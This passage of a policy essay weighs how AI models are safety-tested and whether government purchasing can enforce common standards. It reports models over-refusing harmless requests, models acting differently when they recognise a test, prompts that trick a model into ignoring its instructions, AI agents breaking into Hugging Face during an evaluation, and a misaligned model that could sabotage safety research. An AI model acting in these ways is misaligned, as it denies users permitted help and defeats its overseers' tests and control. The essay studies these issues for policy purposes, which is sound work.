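In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards on their models so that the safeguards wouldn't interfere with the tests.

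When OpenAI tested models on factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more mistakes. Which behaviour is better depends on whether the user would rather have no answer than a wrong one. OpenAI cautioned that exact comparisons were difficult because each company knew its own models better and had different access to them.

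Refusals of dangerous requests raise a similar problem. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three biology requests. The requests in each set have the same framing but different levels of risk, from harmless to dual-use (useful for both research and harm). It also includes 15 requests that any model should refuse. Nine models refused at least 95 per cent of the clearly dangerous requests, but the *RefusalBench* results page shows that, of these nine, Grok 4.20 refused 3 per cent of the harmless requests and Kimi K2.6 refused 91 per cent. In the chemistry tests in *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), Muse Spark 1.1 refused almost everything and DeepSeek V4 Flash refused almost nothing.

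A single safety score therefore needs a rule for trading one kind of mistake against the other. Suppose Model X answers 1 per cent of dangerous requests and refuses 40 per cent of harmless ones, while Model Y answers 4 per cent and refuses 5 per cent. If a dangerous answer counts w times as much as an unnecessary refusal, their penalties are

```
Model X:  0.01w + 0.40
Model Y:  0.04w + 0.05
```

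The penalties are equal when w is about 12. Model X is better at higher values of w and Model Y at lower ones. A biology laboratory and a company that runs a chatbot for teenagers could reasonably disagree about w, so it seems best for evaluators to publish both rates and let buyers weigh them.

### How many trials does a comparison need?

In the example of the 300 refused requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

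Perfect scores are hard to compare. If one model fails 0.1 per cent of the time and another fails 0.5 per cent, the chance of a perfect score in 300 trials is 74 per cent for the first and 22 per cent for the second. About one time in six, both will get a perfect score, even though the second fails five times as often. The trials also have to be independent, so asking 30 questions ten times each is not equivalent to asking 300 different questions.

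Small differences between models take even more work to detect. To tell a failure rate of 2 per cent from one of 3 per cent, evaluators need this many trials for each model:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)²
  ≈ 3,800
```

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5 per cent, the usual significance level. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance, known as the power, of detecting the difference if it is real. With only 300 trials per model, the evaluators would expect about six failures from one model and nine from the other, and would detect the difference only about 12 per cent of the time.

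Running more trials cannot correct a grader's bias. Suppose that, as in the Japanese results, the AI grader misses 49 per cent of the failures of the model with the 2 per cent rate and 63 per cent of the other model's. The models would then appear to fail 1.0 and 1.1 per cent of the time, which would hide almost all of the real difference between them.

Both calculations also assume that the test questions are a random sample of the requests that matter, so they give no information about other kinds of request. In the February 2025 exercise, the Japanese team used 251 prompts that tried to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. They worked on Model 1 in 26.3 per cent of cases in English, with a margin of error of about five points either way, and in 63.7 per cent of cases in Japanese. Thousands more English prompts would have narrowed the margin but would not have revealed the Japanese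 result. Model 1 did worse than Model 2 in both languages, by 3 points in English and 31 points in Japanese.

Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so their scores may not predict how they behave in ordinary use.

### Tests with unpublished questions

Published test questions that end up in training data can distort a comparison between developers' models. Suppose a model would normally answer half of a 600-question test correctly, but its training data included the answers to 100 of the questions. If it gets those 100 right and half of the other 500, it scores 350, or 58 per cent instead of 50. Another developer's equally capable model, trained without those answers, would look worse.

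In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme meant to avoid this problem. Organisations supply unreleased data, developers volunteer their models, and NIST scores every model on the same data in the same way. According to NIST's road map (2026), the public results will name each model and give the uncertainty in its scores.

The programme began with three image-analysis tests. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on quantum dots (tiny devices that trap single electrons), 10,000 on variations in human genes, and 3,000 on recognising public emergencies. The genetics test is large enough to tell a 2 per cent error rate from a 3 per cent one if its trials are independent. The emergencies test uses a detection cost function, which generally combines missed events and false alarms into one penalty, much like the formula for Models X and Y.

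These tests measure capability, not safety, and the programme started with results from only one model, so there was nothing to compare. NIST also tells readers in its *FAQs* not to expect similar performance on new data or tasks. The programme is evidence that a government can build a common testing service, but weaker evidence that such a service can measure safety.

DualChem, released on 28 October 2026, is closer to a safety test. Scale, a company that builds AI tests, developed it under a research agreement with CAISSI, the centre at NIST that tests AI models. Chemists wrote 600 questions about work such as designing and purifying molecules, where the same answer could help a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm. Scale's policy chief said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the company had kept the questions from models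 because models learn widely distributed tests. He also said the government had chosen chemistry as the subject.

*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports Scale's tests of more than 30 models. The models answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly on average, and the best model answered about 67 per cent correctly. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 per cent without AI and 48 per cent with it.

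That is 50% more correct answers. But the graduates with AI help did no better than the average model did alone, if the questions were comparable. They may have doubted the model's correct answers or asked it the wrong questions. So the amount of help that evaluators measure depends on the people as well as the model. To compare two developers' models this way, evaluators would have to randomly assign similar people to each model.

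The models often recognised that a question had a dangerous use and answered it anyway. Sehwag had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This is worrying, but it does not show that every answer was a mistake, because DualChem's questions have legitimate uses by design. The right response depends partly on who is asking, which the model usually cannot check.

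### Should every model get the same settings?

Fixed settings stop developers from choosing the ones that make their own model look good, and they make results easier to reproduce. The network of government institutes has moved towards common methods with NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide whose first step is to decide what an evaluation is for.

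One objection to identical settings is that they can be unfair to models that work differently. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), which tests how well models interpret scientific images, ran every model through 161 tasks three times with the same software and tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60 per cent and GPT-6.1 Sol 59 per cent, but Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often. A strict limit on tool use would probably have put GPT ahead, even though the two models did about equally well without one.

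Based on the hacking puzzles, Seah and colleagues similarly recommend trying different settings on a few tasks, then using the best ones for each model in the full test. They also recommend setting the token limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping. The COBOL testers also adapted their programs to each computer, for example by filling in IBM's names for its files. Those changes didn't affect the calculation, but changing an AI model's temperature can change its answers.

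NIST's August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, goes further towards tailored testing. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. This makes sense for a hospital choosing a model for its own records, but it would not help a regulator compare developers, because two hospitals could build quite different tests.

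The best compromise depends on what the evaluators want to know. In a test of dangerous capability, each model should get the settings that suit it best, because a determined attacker would look for them too. To keep this fair, evaluators can spend the same time and money tuning each model, using practice tasks that do not count towards the score. In a test of safeguards, they should use the product as customers get it, with the developer's own system prompt and filters. In both cases, a second score under common settings would show how much the tuning mattered.

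Publishing the test settings takes little effort and lets outsiders judge whether a comparison is fair, but it does not correct an unfair one. A reader who learns that one developer allowed ten attempts and another allowed one still cannot work out what the second model would have scored with ten.

Secret questions are harder to manage. Outsiders cannot spot mistakes such as the wrong file name in the hacking puzzle, and a developer could record the questions if evaluators send them through its ordinary service. Secrecy also does not stop a test from becoming too easy. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing biology tasks no longer provided useful information about models, though some difficult ones still did. Evaluators can let a few independent experts check the questions for mistakes, and can replace the ones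 that have become too easy. They should keep some old questions in each new version, or they cannot tell whether a score changed because of the model or the test.

Evaluators also need to retest a model after an update because a result, like the 1978 report on IBM's compiler, applies only to the version tested. A full retest is expensive. If a person needs five minutes to mark an answer, marking 3,800 answers takes about 317 hours. AI graders are much faster, but people would still need to check a sample of their marks for each model, since the graders' errors can differ between models. A shorter retest after minor updates would save money but catch only large changes. With 300 trials of each version, evaluators would have about an 80 per cent chance of noticing a rise in the failure rate from 2 per cent to 7 per cent, but would usually miss a rise to 3 per cent.

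## Do governments buy enough AI to impose a safety standard?

A government could make developers run a common safety test by refusing to buy from those that didn't. The Defense Department got COBOL compilers this way when it owned more computers than anyone else in the United States. Federal agencies are much smaller customers for AI, probably accounting for only a few per cent of a leading developer's sales. That is enough to justify some testing and paperwork, but not a long delay to a profitable model. Agencies have also seldom asked for evidence that a model is safe to release. In 2026 the Defense Department tried to make one developer drop its limits on how the military could use its model.

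### How much do federal agencies buy?

Federal spending records are a poor guide to AI developers' government sales because agencies often get a model through another company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department has used Anthropic's Claude models through partner platforms, and contractors build Claude into products they sell to the government. The agency then pays the other company, which passes only part of the payment to Anthropic.

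Anthropic's government business is the easiest to estimate because the company went to court over it. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. Anthropic's annual run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, passed $30 billion in April 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic taps Google and Broadcom for yet more AI chips* (2026). At the April rate, the agreement was worth at most 0.3 per cent of sales.

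Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, gave a higher figure in a court filing in March. He said that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue might be at risk from Defense Department work alone, The Standard reported. If that means $200 million to $900 million, it is 0.7 to 3 per cent of $30 billion.

The true share could be higher or lower than this range. Rao's figure leaves out civilian agencies, which would raise the share, but Anthropic was asking for an emergency order at the time and had a reason to stress its losses. Its other sales were also growing very fast. If total sales doubled after April and federal sales stayed the same, the share would fall to between 0.3 and 1.5 per cent. Other developers may depend on the government more or less than Anthropic does.

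### What could that share pay for?

In the COBOL case, a manufacturer had reason to comply when its profit on government sales exceeded the cost of compliance plus the profit it would lose from other customers. An AI developer's main loss from other customers would probably come from a rule that delayed a model.

The table applies the formula to a developer with $30 billion in annual sales. It assumes, as in the COBOL example, that the developer makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, and that tests, staff and reports cost $20 million a year. Both numbers are guesses. The last two columns show the most the developer could lose in other sales before giving up the government's business became more profitable.

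| Federal sales | Share of all sales | Profit on federal sales | Profit after testing costs | Other sales it could lose | Equivalent in days of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 0.7% | $40 million | $20 million | $100 million | 1 |
| $600 million | 2% | $120 million | $100 million | $500 million | 6 |
| $900 million | 3% | $180 million | $160 million | $800 million | 10 |

On these numbers, the developer would run the tests and write the reports in all three cases. It would be much less willing to hold back a model. If a rule delayed a new model by two months and competitors took a tenth of the developer's sales in that time, the developer would lose $500 million, which is the limit in the middle row. A longer delay, or a threshold that kept the model off the market altogether, would cost more than the government's business was worth.

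A small buyer can therefore get cheap things from a large seller, but not expensive ones.

### Why the government may have more influence than its share suggests

Government approval can help a developer win other customers. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Defense Department cleared it to support top secret work. A bank might take that clearance as a sign that Anthropic keeps data secure. A developer that has invested in clearances also has more to lose if the government stops buying.

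Companies that sell to the government may also want to use one AI model in all their products. The design software company Figma sells federal agencies products with AI features built on Anthropic's Claude. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026), Figma warned investors that a federal ban on Anthropic could harm its own government sales. If Figma had to replace Claude in those products, replacing it everywhere might be simpler.

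Rao thought these indirect effects could cost Anthropic several billion dollars in 2026. If the government could put $3 billion of sales at risk instead of $600 million, the developer in the table could afford to lose about 35 days of other sales rather than six. But Rao was describing the effect of a public blacklisting, which is much harsher than an ordinary purchase rule.

The losses were also smaller than he feared, at least at first. The number of businesses spending at least $1 million a year on Anthropic's products rose from 500 at the end of February to more than 1,000 in early April, during the height of the dispute. But a judge suspended the government's measures on 26 March, so the growth does not show what a lasting ban would have done.

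A developer can also limit the government's influence by making a separate product for it. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Its safeguards and usage rules differ from those of the commercial version. If the department asked for stricter safeguards in Claude Gov, Anthropic would not have to add them to its commercial models.

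### Who needs whom?

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their models for $1. Google followed at 47 cents and xAI at 42 cents. The General Services Administration (GSA) arranged these deals under its OneGov programme.

Developers could not have made money at these prices, so they must have wanted something else, such as goodwill or civil servants who would get used to their products and pay for them later. The offers suggest that developers valued federal customers more than current sales would justify. But the low prices also reduced the government's leverage, because a developer that loses a $1 contract loses almost no revenue. An agency that builds its work around a nearly free model may also find it expensive to leave when the price goes up.

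By late 2026 agencies were paying for what they used. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported a new deal on 27 October that gave agencies 40 per cent off Claude's usage charges with no minimum purchase, which seems a healthier arrangement for the government. The deal is also a sign of how much agencies wanted Claude, because the GSA had withdrawn Anthropic's models from its AI platform eight months earlier.

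### What have federal buyers asked for?

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal spending, issued M-25-22, a memorandum on buying AI. Like COBOL, it is meant to help buyers avoid lock-in. It tells agencies, for example, to ask for data and models that they can move to another supplier. It also bars suppliers from training commercial AI on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. Agencies must test and monitor what they buy, with stricter rules for "high-impact" uses that affect people's rights or safety.

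A second memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. Its main purpose was political neutrality, and it carried out President Trump's order against what he called "woke AI". Agencies must ask developers for some basic documents, including a summary of the model and its acceptable uses, mostly so they can judge whether the model is truthful and neutral.

The GSA then wrote a standard clause for its own AI contracts. Its March 2026 draft would have overridden the seller's commercial terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* connects the draft to the budget office's preference for American AI. The draft would also have given the government a licence to use a model for "any lawful Government purpose". Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports that the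 GSA scaled back the draft in June after companies objected. The GSA limited the licence to the work in each contract, apparently dropped the American-only rule, and exempted AI that is incidental to a purchase.

The June draft was still demanding. Contractors had to report incidents affecting government data within 72 hours, give 30 days' notice of material changes to a model, and disclose whether they had modified a model to comply with laws other than US federal law, which would include Californian and European rules. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had major objections in August, including to the neutrality rules and the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

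The GSA issued the final clause without waiting for formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that the clause took effect on 19 October and included changes industry groups had requested. Some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice, according to *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026).

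FedRAMP, the government's programme for authorising cloud services, is the closest equivalent to the old COBOL tests. Assessors check a service against a common list of security controls, and other agencies can reuse the result. In June 2025 the GSA and the Defense Department authorised Claude at the FedRAMP High level, the strictest for unclassified work. This is good evidence that developers will accept a demanding common check to reach federal customers. But FedRAMP concerns whether outsiders can break into the service and take data, so a model that readily explained how to grow a pathogen could still pass.

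| | Evidence of safety | Portability | Data rights and security | Political neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Testing and monitoring, stricter for high-impact uses | Terms against lock-in | No training on non-public data without consent | Not a main concern |
| M-26-04 | Basic documents about the model | Not a main concern | Not a main concern | Main purpose |
| GSA clause (June draft) | Regular checks of outputs, notice of changes | Right to connect the model to government systems | Control of inputs and outputs, incident reports | Detailed rules |
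| FedRAMP | None about the model's behaviour | None | Main purpose | None |

The evidence in the first column is mostly about whether a model works well for the agency. None of these documents is known to set a pass mark for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. The most useful term for safety may be one in the final GSA clause. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) says this term combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and the buyer's right to run its own tests. An agency could use this right to repeat a safety evaluation after each update, or only to check that the new model still fills in the agency's forms correctly.

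### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove all restrictions on use and accept a term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

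Anthropic refused for two reasons. It did not believe current models were reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which could endanger soldiers and civilians, and it considered mass surveillance of Americans a violation of their fundamental rights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also told the department that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

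The department argued that the law and the government's commanders, not a private company, should decide what the military may do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative research group, argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". This is a reasonable concern for a buyer whose staff may depend on the model in combat.

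At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, the department would either declare the company a supply chain risk or compel it to provide Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest. Hegseth was threatening to ban a product that he might also force the company to supply, which suggests that the department needed Claude more than it wanted to admit.

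Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Defense Department and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The department's formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower. It applied only when customers used Claude directly in their contracts with the department, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei 2026). OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

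Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results so far. On 27 August the federal district court in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The judge found it undisputed that Anthropic could not reach, change or switch off a model once the department had installed it, and that the department and cloud companies tested each new model before using it. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier, but had wrongly gone far beyond that to punish Anthropic.

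On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case, which concerned a different supply-chain law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major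 cases since 2018.

The dispute shows a risk of using government purchasing to make AI safer. Buyers want a product that does what they ask, and safeguards can get in the way, even when nobody is angry. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to enable the model for the agency's work. The agency presumably had good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. But federal staff will notice a refusal that delays their work much sooner than one that stops someone else from making a weapon.

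The dispute also shows a weakness in the compliance formula. Accepting the Pentagon's terms would have cost Anthropic little money directly, and refusing put hundreds of millions of dollars at risk, so the formula would have predicted acceptance. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It may also have worried about losing staff or customers who cared about the limits, and such losses are hard to measure. Developers can turn down profitable demands on principle, and the same motive may lead some to adopt safeguards that no buyer has asked for.

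### Should governments use purchasing to make AI safer?

David Rubenstein, an American law professor, argued in *Acquiring Ethical AI* (2021) that agencies should examine the risks of an AI system before they buy it, and that their buying power could push the industry towards more trustworthy products. An agency has to write a contract anyway, so it can add a safety term without waiting for a new law. It can also refuse to pay if the vendor breaks that term, which is simpler than suing.

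Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, took the opposite view in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence: A "Regulatory Hallucination"* (2024). He argued that public buyers lack the skills to regulate AI through their contracts, and that they have a conflict of interest because they also want to use the technology. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports his point about the conflict of interest. The final GSA clause gives some support to his point about skills, since the right to test a new model is of little use to an agency with nobody who can test it.

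Rubenstein's argument is stronger when the agency itself would suffer from a bad product. An agency that pays benefits wants a model that calculates them correctly, just as the Defense Department wanted programs it could move between computers. It has less reason to pay more, or wait longer, for a model that is less likely to help a terrorist, because its own budget would bear the cost while the benefit would be shared by the whole public, including people in other countries. A president or Congress could order agencies to ask for evidence of this kind of safety anyway, but could also order them to ask for fewer safeguards.

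The negotiations over the GSA clause also suggest that sellers can bargain. The government began with a licence for any lawful purpose and settled for something much narrower in its June draft. Companies might similarly weaken a safety clause, especially if agencies wanted to keep using their models.

### Allied governments, private customers and insurers

Several governments could buy AI jointly and require the same tests. If US allies together bought as much AI as the federal government does, the figure in the middle row of the table would rise from 2 per cent of sales to 4 per cent, and the developer could afford to lose about 13 days of other sales instead of six. The government institutes that already test models together have some of the expertise needed to write the requirement. But they do not control their governments' purchases, and it is hard to find examples of governments jointly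 buying AI in return for safety evidence.

Private companies buy far more AI than governments do. In April, 1,000 customers were each spending at least $1 million a year on Anthropic's products. Together they spent at least $1 billion a year, more than the upper end of the estimate for Defense Department work. Zava recommends that private buyers copy the structure of the GSA clause when they renew their contracts, because notice that a model will be withdrawn is little use without time and access to test its replacement. He does not assume that they will have the GSA's bargaining power.

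Large customers could insist on such terms individually, but they would mostly test for their own problems. A bank might check that a new model still reads loan applications correctly and does not leak customers' data, but it would have little reason to check whether the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Over a hundred private customers contacted Anthropic about the Pentagon dispute, but they were worried about the consequences of associating with the company rather than the safety of its models.

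Insurers have a more direct reason to care about accidents. They could charge a developer less if it passed a common test, or refuse to cover one that did not take it. This could work well for ordinary losses, such as a faulty model deleting a customer's records, but the worst risks are too large for this. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that any single insurer, and possibly even the whole industry, might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

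An insurer has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the maximum it has agreed to pay. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected loss to society is $500 million a year. If the policy covers at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected loss is $1 million a year, so it would offer the developer a discount of at most that amount each year for removing the risk entirely.

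### What can the law do that a purchase cannot?

A developer can refuse to sell to a government, but it must still obey that government's laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, report on the risks of a new model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

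New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws apply to a developer whether or not the state buys anything from it. Neither sets a common test or limit for dangerous capabilities, so they standardise what developers must disclose more than how safe their systems must be.

The fines are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, which a developer with $30 billion in annual sales takes in about every 18 minutes. New York can charge up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Losing the federal sales in the table would cost the developer between $40 million and $180 million a year in profit. A purchase rule could therefore punish a single violation more severely than either state law, if the government were willing to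 stop buying. The laws may still have more effect than the fines alone would, because a public finding that a developer had lied about safety could drive away customers and investors.

The federal government can also give direct orders. After an order that affected Anthropic in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue. He thought such reactive regulation could discourage research and push foreign customers away from American models. An order can stop a release that a purchase rule could not, but developers cannot easily prepare for a standard they learn about only when the order arrives.

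A purchase rule has the least effect on models that a developer uses only internally. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. It warns that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could undermine that work or introduce flaws into future models. This could happen before any customer sees the model. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were also taking part in an internal evaluation.

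A government could try to cover these models by requiring every supplier to report on its internal systems as well as the product it sells. But a developer could refuse, and would have more reason to if its internal models were worth more to it than its federal sales. California's law already requires some of this reporting from large developers, who must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. The developers do these assessments themselves and choose the tests.

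## Who should write an AI safety specification, who should check it, and when?

COBOL's manufacturers had less freedom than AI developers have under California's law. They wrote most of the language, with some help from government staff, but by the 1970s a Navy office was checking whether each compiler matched the specification. AI developers and the government could divide the work on a safety specification in the same way. Alternatively, the government could both write the specification and test against it, or an independent body could do one or both jobs.

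### Three ways to divide the work

The best reason to let developers write the specification, with the government testing against it, is that developers know their models best, including unreleased ones. They can tell early when a proposed test won't work. Rivals can also restrain one another, as they did on the COBOL committee, where RCA had a commercial reason to object to a feature that favoured Univac's machines. This restraint would probably be weaker in AI safety, because a danger threshold set too high would save every developer money, and few would have a commercial reason to object.

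Those who write a specification can also limit what the tester can check. When the National Bureau of Standards ruled that manufacturers could decide the size of intermediate results, the Navy's testers had to drop every formula from their programs. If AI developers wrote a specification that let each of them set its own danger threshold, a government tester could do little more than confirm that each had set one and kept to it.

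A government that both writes and checks the specification can use secret knowledge about weapons and hacking, and it earns nothing from selling models. It can also act without waiting for competitors to agree. The main weakness is that nobody outside the government can catch its mistakes or resist political pressure on its staff. Openness reduces this problem. The US highway safety agency crashes cars, analyses the results and sets national standards, but it also publishes the crash data, so a manufacturer or a customer can dispute its conclusions.

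An independent body could judge models without selling them or answering to a president. But it would need money and access to the models, and whoever provided those could put pressure on it.

### What the US government set up in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to prepare a classified testing process and a voluntary framework for developers.

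The tests measure how good an AI model is at advanced cyber operations. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. The order covers only cyber capability, so it would not apply to a model that could coach a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

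Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", organisations that get a model early partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure such as power and water. The order counts the 30 days back from release to these partners, not from public release as press accounts often do, so the public could wait longer. The order also says that this part does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit.

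*US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of the order had a much longer review window. The agencies then negotiated the details with developers over the summer. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but would not describe it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified, and that the White House kept the framework private even though it is not classified.

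The next day officials went through the framework with more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) says that the framework applies only to closed models and, for the time being, leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Those at the meeting were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so the framework may not have been as final as described.

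The White House had not released the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

The White House did release a different document at the end of September, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, accept outside evaluation, and have an independent committee of the board review reports on their internal controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Mark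 Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start.

| | Classified cyber tests | August framework | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Federal agencies | Federal agencies, after talks with developers | The White House and six companies |
| Who checks | NSA | Federal agencies, with details unpublished | Outside evaluators and company boards |
| Public text | No | No | Yes |
| Penalty for ignoring it | None in the order | None in the order | None announced |

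The cyber tests are a clear case of a government both writing a specification and checking it, while the Joint Commitment is closer to self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered it a positive step in many ways that left other questions about governing AI unanswered. It is hard to see how anyone could enforce the commitment, since the administration still had not said by November how it would monitor the companies.

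### How voluntary is the scheme?

Two events in June made developers' participation look not entirely voluntary. The Commerce Department used an export control order to make Anthropic take two of its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and officials approved each partner individually.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had in practice created a mandatory system of approval before release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) made the same criticism in August. The first organisation leans right and the second left, so the criticism isn't just partisan.

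Just Security, a legal website, pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created a compulsory permit system without authority from Congress, and the order does not rely on any. Both views can be right, because the framework does not oblige a developer to take part, but the government can use other powers, such as export controls, against one that refuses. Breaking Defense (2026) also read the order as giving developers no way to opt out of NSA assessment, even if they share nothing before release.

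Orders to individual companies are not a specification, though. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in June that interventions without clear rules were creating major uncertainty for the industry. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it was using.

### Can a secret specification be a common one?

Anyone could buy the first COBOL specification from the Government Printing Office, and manufacturers could later buy the test programs on tape. The NSA has better reasons to keep its tests secret. A developer that knew the hacking tasks could train its model on them, and a hostile government could learn which kinds of attack worried the agency most. Brianna Rosen of IAPS, an AI policy research institute, welcomed the classified tests as a step towards managing these risks more systematically.

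The test can serve as a common standard for the NSA, which can compare models' results if it gives every model the same secret tasks under suitable settings. It is much less useful to others. A developer can ask the government about a particular model, but cannot design one to stay under a threshold it doesn't know. A bank cannot require the test in a contract, and an allied government cannot adopt it unless the United States shares it.

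Secrecy can also hide mistakes. An error like the misnamed file in the joint hacking exercise could make a dangerous model look harmless in a classified test, and neither the developer nor independent researchers could find the error.

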